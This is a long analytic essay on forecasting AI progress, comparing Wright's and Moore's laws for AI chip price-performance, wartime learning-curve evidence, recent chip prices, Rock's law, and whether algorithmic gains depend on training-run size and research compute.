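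Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip. In this literature, it means more broadly that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage every year, regardless of how much is produced. A forecaster who extends a hardware price trend, as Cotra did, uses Moore's law in this sense and so assumes that spending has no effect on price-performance. Under Wright's law, spending improves price-performance because it increases production, which lowers costs.

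As Sahal pointed out in 1979, Wright's law and Moore's law can produce identical data. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, or 0.40 OOM. If growth stays steady for long enough, cumulative output grows at the same rate. A doubling is 0.30 OOM, so cumulative output doubles 1.33 times a year. Under Wright's law, each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, or 0.097 OOM, so costs fall by about 0.13 OOM a year. This is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, the same line Moore's law predicts for a technology that improves by 0.13 OOM a year.

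An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and find learning where there is none. Suppose that experience has no effect, that costs fall 0.13 OOM a year for unrelated reasons, and that spending grows 0.27 OOM a year. Buyers then get 0.40 OOM more computing power each year. Anyone who fits Wright's law to these figures gets an exponent of 0.13/0.40, or about 0.32, and reports a 20 percent learning rate. Cheaper products sell more, so part of the relationship between cost and output comes from the effect of cost on output. The economist William Nordhaus raised this objection to experience curves, and *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses his model to show how the error arises.

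### How well the two laws forecast

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. It used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data up to some past year and checking its forecasts against later data. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The size of the forecast errors depended about ten times more on the technology than on the formula.

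Nagy and colleagues also tested Nordhaus's formula, which includes both cumulative output and time. It fit past data well, but its out-of-sample errors were so large and inconsistent that the researchers dropped it from the ranking. They took this as a sign that learning is hard to separate from other sources of progress.

In *How predictable is technological progress*, Farmer and Lafond tested only Moore's law and cited an earlier comparison by Nagy and colleagues as roughly a tie for first place between Moore's law and Wright's law. The follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, compares the two laws on 51 technologies. Wright's law wins only slightly, even though it has the considerable advantage of using actual future output, which a real forecaster would not know. For transistors, the unexplained yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost have a standard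 deviation of 0.226 under Wright's law and 0.240 under Moore's. For hard disks, Wright's law does worse, at 0.364 against 0.314.

The paper attributes this to cumulative output being a running total, which smooths out fluctuations in production. Production of most of these products also grew fairly steadily. Cumulative output therefore gives Wright's law almost no information beyond the date.

Moore's law and Wright's law give nearly the same results under steady growth, but the choice between them matters when spending is about to slow. Suppose that growth in chip output drops from 0.40 to 0.10 OOM a year for a decade. Moore's law still gives a 19-fold improvement in price-performance. Under Wright's law with a 20 percent learning rate, price-performance improves only about 3.2-fold, because cumulative output grows about 37-fold instead of the 10,000-fold expected without the slowdown. Lafond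 and his co-authors recommend the time trend for business as usual and the experience curve for policy questions, provided that experience does lower costs.

The same paper cites some evidence that costs can fall exponentially without exponential growth in experience. Magee and colleagues measured experience by yearly patents and found this pattern in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially.

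### Evidence from wartime factories

To measure the effect of output on cost, researchers need output to change at an uneven rate and for reasons unrelated to cost. American arms production in the Second World War nearly met both conditions. The armed forces ordered what they needed at the front, and a War Department review board wrote of procurement that "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Production also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell.

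Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling more or less continuously. Accumulated experience explains this better than current scale does. By contrast, Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped growing once production slowed, but Lafond and colleagues report that his finding does not hold across their data.

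Researchers assembled three datasets and estimated how much of each month's change in cost was associated with growth in cumulative output and how much with a constant time trend.

| Cost measure | Number of series | Cost fall per doubling of cumulative output | Share of cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 4% | 60% |
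| Contract price indices | 10, of which 7 in the regression | 7% | 54% |

Experience and the time trend contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs, and the journal version by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) reaches the same conclusion. The learning rates in the table are well below Wright's 20 percent because the time trend accounts for part of that fall. The labour figures show the strongest learning, but they come mostly from aircraft factories and may also reflect new machinery.

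The contract data are the weakest of the three. When Lafond and colleagues let each series have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate became too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The other main uncertainty is how much factories had produced before the war. The researchers varied their assumptions about this and found that the time trend's share could not plausibly exceed about 70 percent.

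The effect could be weaker for chips than for wartime goods, because many wartime factories made one fixed design in large numbers, whereas Nvidia replaces its designs every few years. Irwin and Klenow found that experience carried over from one generation of memory chips to the next in only two of the seven cases they examined, but that firms learned a lot from each other's production. Research spending could strengthen the effect, because chip makers with growing sales can afford more research. The wartime study had no product-level data on research spending.

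At face value, the three wartime learning rates imply that growth of 0.40 OOM a year in output improves price-performance by 0.02 to 0.09 OOM a year. A simple experience curve at Wright's rate would give 0.13.

### When supply cannot keep up

Over a year or so, manufacturers mostly have to work with the factories they already own. If the industry spends 60 percent more on chips and the price per chip rises 15 percent, buyers get 39 percent more chips (1.60/1.15 ≈ 1.39), and price-performance falls by 13 percent.

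The split between higher prices and more chips depends on how much supply responds to price. If output rises by e percent for each 1 percent rise in price, then price increases account for a share 1/(1 + e) of the growth in spending, measured in logarithms. In the example, e is about 2.4 and the share is 30 percent. If e is zero, buyers who spend 60 percent more get the same chips at 60 percent higher prices. A single developer can then get more computation only by outbidding others for chips they would have used.

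A shortage of a single component can make computation more expensive. An AI accelerator (a chip specialised for AI work) needs memory, advanced packaging to join memory and processor, and a data centre with electricity. If memory makes up a fifth of a server's cost and its price doubles, the server costs 20 percent more even if processor prices stay the same. A power shortage is less visible because it doesn't change chip prices, but it leaves chips idle, so each dollar buys less computation. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which gives a rough idea of how long a shortage of power and buildings could last.

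Shortages can also speed up learning. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) studied American aircraft plants during World War II, using shifts in demand between aircraft with different strategic roles to isolate the effect of orders. More orders raised productivity, mainly in plants already close to full capacity, which improved their production methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. The pressure that first raises prices may therefore help lower costs later. Chip factories might have less room for such improvements, since they already try to keep expensive machines running as much as possible.

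### Chip prices since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that, from 2023 to the end of 2025, the AI chip performance that an average dollar bought grew 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. This is 0.17 OOM a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. That is faster than Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years and much faster than Barnett expected, but three years of data are too few to settle a dispute about several decades. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did at launch in 2016, which is also 0.17 OOM a year over nine years.

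These are estimated purchase prices, because most of the chips have no single list price. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, Epoch AI infers what buyers paid from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses the cost of having those chips made.

Epoch AI's price series is a limited test of whether spending raises prices, because it uses a single price for every chip except Nvidia's H100 and H200, which it treats as one product with a separate price for each year. If a shortage made any other chip more expensive halfway through its sales run, the series would not show the increase. Most of the change in the series comes from buyers switching to newer chips.

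Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures gives the following totals.

| Year | Spending on AI chips, billion 2025 dollars | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | | |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.1× | 23% |
| 2025 | 196 | 1.6× | 91% |

Price-performance improved least in the year when spending grew fastest. A shortage would produce this pattern, but product cycles explain it at least as well. In the second quarter of 2024, about 70 percent of spending still went to the H100 and H200. By the end of 2025, 79 percent went to Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300, which offer roughly twice the performance per dollar. With only two yearly changes to compare, the negative relationship in the table is very weak evidence about how spending affects price-performance.

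The H100's own price is more informative. Epoch AI estimates it at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Quarterly spending on the H100 and H200 grew more than twelvefold between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, so a large increase in demand did not raise the estimated price. But these figures are rough, and a seller can ration scarce chips through waiting lists instead of raising the price.

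A boom can also keep prices high by letting sellers retain their cost savings. If a chip's production cost falls 20 percent while the seller's margin grows from 50 to 60 percent of the price, the buyer pays the same price as before. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia earns a relatively high margin. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but this compares Google's procurement cost with Nvidia's selling price, so some of the gap is Nvidia's profit. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling these chips to outside customers. If competition or weaker demand forced Nvidia to accept a smaller margin, performance per dollar would jump without any technical progress, perhaps just as spending growth slowed.

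Some buyers will pay much more for computation when they can't get the usual chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export controls. It offers about a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar, yet customers spent about $18 billion on it between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The H20's disadvantage is smaller for work that depends more on memory than on peak speed, and the shortage came from export controls rather than high spending.

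Forecasters should also check that their price-performance series measures what their model needs. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that runs twice as fast at half the precision scores no higher, even though a developer who trains at the lower precision gets more FLOP per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit performance throughout, which keeps the comparison consistent but ignores the faster, less precise formats on newer chips. Epoch AI's figures also assume peak speed and exclude the rest of the server, and they would not change if networking or electricity costs rose.

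### Rock's law

Even if higher output makes chips cheaper, the factories that make them, called fabs, keep getting more expensive. Rock's law says that the cost of a leading fab doubles every four years. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* cited it to argue that hardware forecasts implicitly assume ever-larger budgets. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, spent $17 billion on a fab that opened in 2020. If such costs kept doubling every four years while the world economy doubled every 25, a single fab would cost as much as the world's entire annual output by about 2080.

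That can't happen, so something has to slow down first. The commenter estimated that keeping fab spending at a stable share of the economy would mean slowing its growth by a factor of about six. If fab spending had caused the whole trend in price-performance, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.5 years to about 20. The commenter also cited a slower estimate of cost growth, 13 percent a year from 2001 to 2014, which would delay the problem but not remove it.

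Another commenter replied that output per fab has also grown exponentially, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly constant. This is a good answer to the claim that Rock's law makes chips more expensive, but it doesn't fully address the concern about budgets, because a fab is hard to scale down. The first commenter, who works in the industry, pointed out that a fab built for a fiftieth of the money would produce much less than a fiftieth of the output. A leading fab might contain about ten extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. ASML, which makes them, sold 42 in 2021 at around €150 million each, and nobody knows how to build a smaller version that works.

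Under Rock's law, the cost of a new chip fab doubles every four years, so the industry's budget has to grow by at least 0.075 OOM a year to keep pace. Spending on AI chips grew 0.21 OOM in 2025, nearly three times as fast. Only part of that money reaches the fabs, but spending still seems to be growing fast enough for now. That could change once chip spending reaches a ceiling as a share of world output. It could then grow only as fast as the economy, and growth of 3 percent a year is only 0.013 OOM, too slow to keep up with the cost of new fabs.

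This matters for Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, because the spending ceiling doesn't slow hardware progress in either one. If Rock's law holds, hardware progress would weaken at about the same time as spending growth, and the dates at the late end of the forecast would move even later. The reply about output per fab suggests that the slowdown would be milder than a factor of six.

### The sign of the link over time

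The wartime learning rates allow a rough estimate of how strong the long-run link is. Let g_S be growth in the industry's spending on chips and a the yearly improvement that has nothing to do with output. The computing power sold grows at g_S + g_H, where g_H is growth in price-performance. Wright's law then gives g_H = a + w(g_S + g_H), or

g_H = (a + w × g_S) / (1 − w)

Under the three wartime estimates of w, an extra 0.10 OOM a year of spending growth adds between 0.006 and 0.028 OOM a year to price-performance growth. The earlier illustrative example for calculating dates used standard deviations of 0.10 for spending growth and 0.04 for price-performance growth. If the two are linked only through experience, the three estimates correspond to correlations of about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.7. Wright's 20 percent learning rate would add 0.047 OOM a year, which is more than the example's 0.04 standard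 deviation for price-performance growth.

The short-run price increase can easily be larger than the long-run decrease. In the example with 60 percent more spending, buyers at first pay 15 percent more per chip. If supply then catches up and output stays 60 percent above its previous path, the wartime estimates imply that chips end up 3 to 10 percent cheaper than they would otherwise have been. The shift from higher to lower prices probably takes at least the two years needed to build a large data centre, and longer if the shortage is in fabs.

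The correlation between spending and price-performance is probably negative for a forecast one or two years ahead, or close to zero if sellers ration chips without raising prices. For a forecast ten years ahead, it is probably positive. A simulation can include both effects by making the yearly shocks to the two factors negatively correlated and giving their long-term growth rates a positive correlation of perhaps 0.3. This would change a forecast only slightly, because even a correlation of 0.5 between the long-term rates barely moved the dates in the earlier example.

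## Do algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run?

Some algorithmic gains do grow with the size of the training run. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, probably saves a larger share of computation in large training runs than in small ones. Most minor improvements seem to save about the same share at any size, and a few may save a smaller share as runs grow. Developers who scale up therefore gain more efficiency from algorithms they already have, so measured algorithmic progress rises with spending and price-performance. The main experiments used tiny models, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

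### One multiplier or a function of scale

Researchers usually rate an algorithm by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. A method that needs a third of the computation has a gain of 3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) replaces this single number with a function f(C). A model trained with the new algorithm on C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as one trained with the old algorithm on C FLOP. The gain is scale-dependent if f rises with C, whereas if f is constant, one multiplier gives the gain at every scale.

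In the formula for affordable compute, C is effective compute, measured in terms of the old algorithm, and C/f(C) is physical compute, S × H. The third factor, A, is f(C). Unless f is constant, A depends on spending and price-performance, and a published rate such as "3× a year" combines the effect of better algorithms with the effect of bigger budgets for the same algorithms.

Scaling laws show how strong the dependence is. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls with training compute roughly as

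loss = E + a × C^−α

where E is a floor that no model can beat and α sets how quickly more compute helps. Two algorithms with the same α give parallel lines on a logarithmic chart, so the gain is constant. If the new algorithm has a larger α, setting the two losses equal gives

C_old = constant × C_new^(α_new/α_old)

The gain, C_old/C_new, then grows as C_new^γ, with γ = α_new/α_old − 1.

### Many small changes

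*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the best-known attempt to summarise progress with a single multiplier. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tried to identify which inventions account for this gain.

The first experiments were ablations, which replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

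| What changed | Gain |
|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its internal signals | 1.87× |
| The method that adjusts parameters during training | 1.67× |
| How the network represents word order | 1.44× |
| The function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| How the size of training steps changes over time | under 1.05× |

The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates, including one for the move to the Transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7×, but the complete modern model was only 7.9× as efficient as the older architecture. The researchers suspect that removing a part from a modern design lowers efficiency more than adding it originally raised it, because the remaining parts were chosen to work with it.

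Estimates from other studies add perhaps 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into units. These bring the total to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Two changes that pay off at scale

Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time and have to fit everything they have read into a running memory. A Transformer compares each word directly with the others in the passage. It can process all the words at once during training and makes better use of long passages.

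Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and modern Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9× as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss threshold and 29× as much to reach a harder one. The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so γ is about 0.39, and every tenfold increase in physical compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large. An early-style Transformer without four later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's, so the gain from those improvements grows little with compute.

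The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training data, so with a fixed budget, a larger model means less training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and the dataset only 1.9 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used the same compute but a quarter of the data (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

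The old rule becomes less efficient as compute budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute it wastes, assuming the Chinchilla scaling law is correct. The formula gives almost no waste at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a factor of 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴.

For a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they extrapolate a gain of 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule, 3.7× from switching to Chinchilla's rule, and 2.6× from everything else they count, which multiply to about 3,360×. On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of this total, and the Transformer alone for 72 percent. The total is still short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, which might come from data, inventions they did not count, or errors in the extrapolation.

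### If compute growth slows

If physical compute grows 4.1× a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, and γ is 0.39, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 1.7× a year even without new inventions. If compute grows only about 2× a year, which is half the original rate in log terms, the advantage grows about 1.3× a year. If compute stops growing, the advantage stays constant. Measured algorithmic progress slows in both cases, even though researchers discover the same ideas on the same dates.

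Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, estimates the difference using figures from an earlier version of the study. With training runs growing as they actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so gains at constant scale would be much slower still in a period without a comparable invention.

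A forecaster can write this link as

g_A = d + γ × (g_S + g_H)

where d is growth in algorithmic efficiency that does not depend on the size of the run. In the earlier example, which closes its gap in 6 years, flat spending from the start would stretch the wait to 10 years if the factors are independent. With γ at 0.39, algorithmic growth also falls from 0.48 to 0.32 OOM a year, and the wait becomes 13.5 years.

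Scale dependence has a much smaller effect on the spread of dates under ordinary uncertainty. With the example's standard deviations, a γ of 0.39 implies that growth in algorithmic efficiency has a correlation of only about 0.2 with growth in spending and under 0.1 with growth in price-performance. Scale dependence therefore matters most to forecasts in which spending reaches a ceiling.

These calculations leave out any effect that compute has on discovery by letting researchers run more experiments. They also assume that future inventions will resemble the Transformer, which is doubtful.

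### A long extrapolation from small models

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM about 20 million. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), finds scale dependence plausible but objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, because the dependence might itself change with scale.

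The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. A gain of 1,300× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means that an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match the Transformer, about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM runs in the study used.

Small errors in the exponents therefore have large effects on the total. When Gundlach and colleagues vary the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent and keep the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. The estimate also changed between versions. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for ICML 2026 gives 6,930×, twice the later figure. The share due to scale-dependent changes is close to 90 percent in both versions.

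The results that introduced the Transformer provide a partial check on the extrapolation, which implies a gain of about 77× at 2017 levels of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of 20 to 50× from the original translation experiments. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates 7.2× from past models, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7×. The three methods measure different things, but the extrapolation already gives the highest figure when extended only a fairly short distance.

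Poor tuning of the LSTM could exaggerate the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and chose a single-layer LSTM because it scaled better than a two-layer one. But they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers. The Chinchilla figure depends on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule the developers followed.

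### Progress compared with what?

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows about 63 percent a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, which gives a measured rate of zero.

A forecaster who takes a rate of algorithmic progress from one reference and a compute requirement from another can count the same gain twice. The Direct Approach, for example, derives its requirement from a scaling law for Transformer language models. That requirement already reflects the Transformer's steeper curve, so treating the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs as further algorithmic progress would count it again.

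When progress is measured from an early Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction includes only the 3.7× gain from Chinchilla's rule and the 2.6× gain from other changes. These multiply to 9.6× between 2017 and 2023, or about 1.5× a year, half the usual estimate of 3×. This probably understates progress because it leaves out better data.

### Do new architectures change the exponent?

Gundlach and colleagues cite studies by Hestness and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues that found little change in scaling exponents across architectures. Many theorists think that the exponent depends mainly on the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that when Transformers were trained on progressively simplified versions of natural language, the exponents changed steadily with the complexity of the text. This supports the theorists' view but doesn't rule out an additional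 effect of architecture.

The best new evidence for such an effect comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They add layers to a Transformer partway through training. For each architecture, they fit a separate rule for allocating compute, so that no design is handicapped. The growing model needs 1.55× less compute than a standard Transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8× less at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run using eight times as much compute as the largest run in the fit matched the predicted curve, which is a better test than Gundlach and colleagues were able to run.

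Chen and colleagues project a gain of 2.7× at 10²⁵ FLOP. Between the last two figures, the gain grows by only about 11 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, so γ is about 0.05. If future inventions are like this one, the implied correlation between spending and algorithmic efficiency falls from 0.2 to about 0.02. With flat spending, the example's gap would close in 10.3 years, slightly later than under independence. Chen and colleagues also note that most known improvements change the constant but not the exponent. Their example is Muon, a newer training method that saves a similar share of compute at every scale tested.

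The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also grow with scale, as the Transformer's does. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two studies that find it grows with scale, one putting it at about 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× at 10²⁰. The studies disagree widely on the size of the gain, since the larger figure is for the smaller run. If either is right that the gain grows with scale, scale-dependent changes account for even more than 88 percent of the reconstructed gain.

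### Gains that shrink

Sanderson and colleagues divide innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They classify the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention as compute-dependent. From published results, they estimate gains of 7 to 11× for mixture-of-experts models and 4.8 to 7× for sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the others. The compute-independent innovations have smaller gains, such as 1.7× for rotary position embeddings, a way of representing word order.

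They then tested several innovations in Transformers with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Innovation | Their classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (less memory per word) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling of internal signals) | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
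| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The two above plus FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The gains from the supposedly compute-independent innovations fell sharply in the larger model, and the combined gain almost halved. If that decline continued at larger scales, these innovations would have a negative γ, which would partly offset the Transformer's positive γ. The gains from the two compute-dependent innovations rose with model size, but neither exceeded 1.

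This is weak evidence in either direction. Sanderson and colleagues tested only two model sizes and stopped every run after 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps that full training would take. Some of the reported gains are also hard to reconcile with the losses. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a gain of at least 1 under the study's definition.

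Better data could also lose some value at scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using combinations of designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Newer designs gave a 3.7× gain and newer datasets a 12× gain, measured by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They suspect that careful filtering helps small models more, because large models have enough capacity to also learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites a study which found that not filtering at all works best when there is enough compute.

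Patel and Han's small gain from model design agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that later changes to the Transformer did little at small scale. But Patel and Han's 12× gain from data is much larger than the 3× or less that Gundlach and colleagues allowed for. The two gains also overlap, so Patel and Han measure a joint improvement of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, rather than the 44× that multiplying them would give. They acknowledge that their runs may be too small to show gains that depend on scale.

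### Why past models have not settled it

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had data on much larger models. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, and then modelled capability as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and the estimate of how quickly b rises comes from leading models. The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, with a range of 1- to 50-fold.

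If algorithmic gains depended on scale, k would change, but the model uses one value of k for all algorithms. Ho and colleagues write that progress might be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but that they don't have enough data to test this in detail. Their estimate of 6× a year is therefore compatible with gains growing with scale or staying the same. The newest of the three families has the lowest k, 0.12 against 0.18 and 0.20, whereas steeper scaling would produce a higher k. But each family has only four models, and the researchers distrust the newest family's figure.

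It is even less clear whether gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, depend on scale. Forethought expects them to grow with scale, because a model has to succeed some of the time before there is anything to reward, but it knows of no study that measures the gain as a function of compute. Epoch AI notes that models improved considerably over the year before its February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence explains poorly. It considers better data the more likely cause.

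## Does the pace of algorithmic discovery depend on research compute?

The pace of algorithmic discovery probably depends on research compute, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work, and experiments use compute. How much it depends on compute is far less clear, because more or better researchers might make up for a shortage of compute. The main attempt to measure this gives opposite answers under two reasonable assumptions.

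The question matters most for forecasts in which spending slows. If discovery depends heavily on compute, slower spending growth slows both the growth of training runs and the discovery of better algorithms. This effect is separate from scale-dependent gains, which need no new discoveries.

### The idea-production equation

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker set out a simple model of the link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

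dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is experimental compute, which researchers use for experiments rather than the final training run. The exponent λ sets how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles the pace of discovery. The exponent β sets how much harder the next proportional improvement becomes as algorithms get better.

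Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments raise the growth rate, and past progress lowers it. If experimental compute stays constant, algorithms keep improving but at an ever slower rate. If experimental compute grows steadily, g_A settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so that λ × g_E = β × g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

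*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates λ/β at about 0.95 from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. On that estimate, a tenfold increase in research inputs eventually makes algorithms about nine times as efficient.

To get from algorithms to capabilities, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. They assume that it depends only on effective compute. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at steady rates, and within the model this can happen only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. If training and experimental compute also grow at a common rate g, then

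growth in time horizon = constant × (1 + λ/β) × g

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. This result depends on treating experimental compute as the only input to research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker call this assumption contestable and note that it rules out any self-sustaining acceleration from software alone.

### A slowdown that counts twice

In the earlier example, which closes a gap of 6 OOM in 6 years, the ratio of algorithmic growth to growth in physical compute is 0.92, close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate of λ/β. In a variant of this example, spending grows by 0.10 OOM a year from the start instead of 0.40.

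| Case | Physical compute, OOM a year | Algorithms, OOM a year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 0.52 | 0.48 | 6.0 |
| Slowdown, algorithms unaffected | 0.22 | 0.48 | 8.6 |
| Slowdown, algorithms slow in proportion | 0.22 | 0.20 | 14.2 |

A forecaster who treats the factors as independent expects a delay of 2.6 years. Under the proportional rule the delay is 8.2 years, and slower discovery accounts for 5.6 of them.

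The figure of 14.2 years is somewhat too high because algorithmic growth would fall to its new rate gradually. A lab keeps the compute it already has when its compute growth slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that algorithmic growth normally moves halfway to its new rate within months, and they acknowledge that this takes longer when compute grows slowly. In the example, it takes about 1.4 years if λ is 1. Solving the equation for the whole path gives a wait of 13.4 years if λ is 1 and 12.6 years if λ is 0.5, both still well above 8.6 years.

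The rule also implies correlations that a forecaster can use in a simulation. With the example's standard deviations and a ratio of 0.92, algorithmic growth has a correlation of about 0.46 with spending growth and 0.18 with growth in price-performance. With these correlations, the 10–90% range for the date widens from 4.6–8.5 years to about 4.5–9.2 years. Scale-dependent gains implied a correlation with spending of only about 0.2.

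But 0.46 is probably too high, because spending on the largest training run differs from spending on research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. With that split, a developer could double the compute for its final runs by cutting the compute for experiments by a ninth. A sudden jump in training budgets therefore might not lead to more experiments, although the two budgets are likely to grow together over a decade.

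### What the Llama and Qwen models can test

If the time horizon responds to effective compute as the model requires, AI models of different sizes that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, and the slope should be the same for every set of algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ mainly in size. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

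A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, the shared slope explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The Llama developers had trained every size on the same amount of text, which wastes compute in some sizes, and correcting for this raised R² to 0.949. The corrected slope is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

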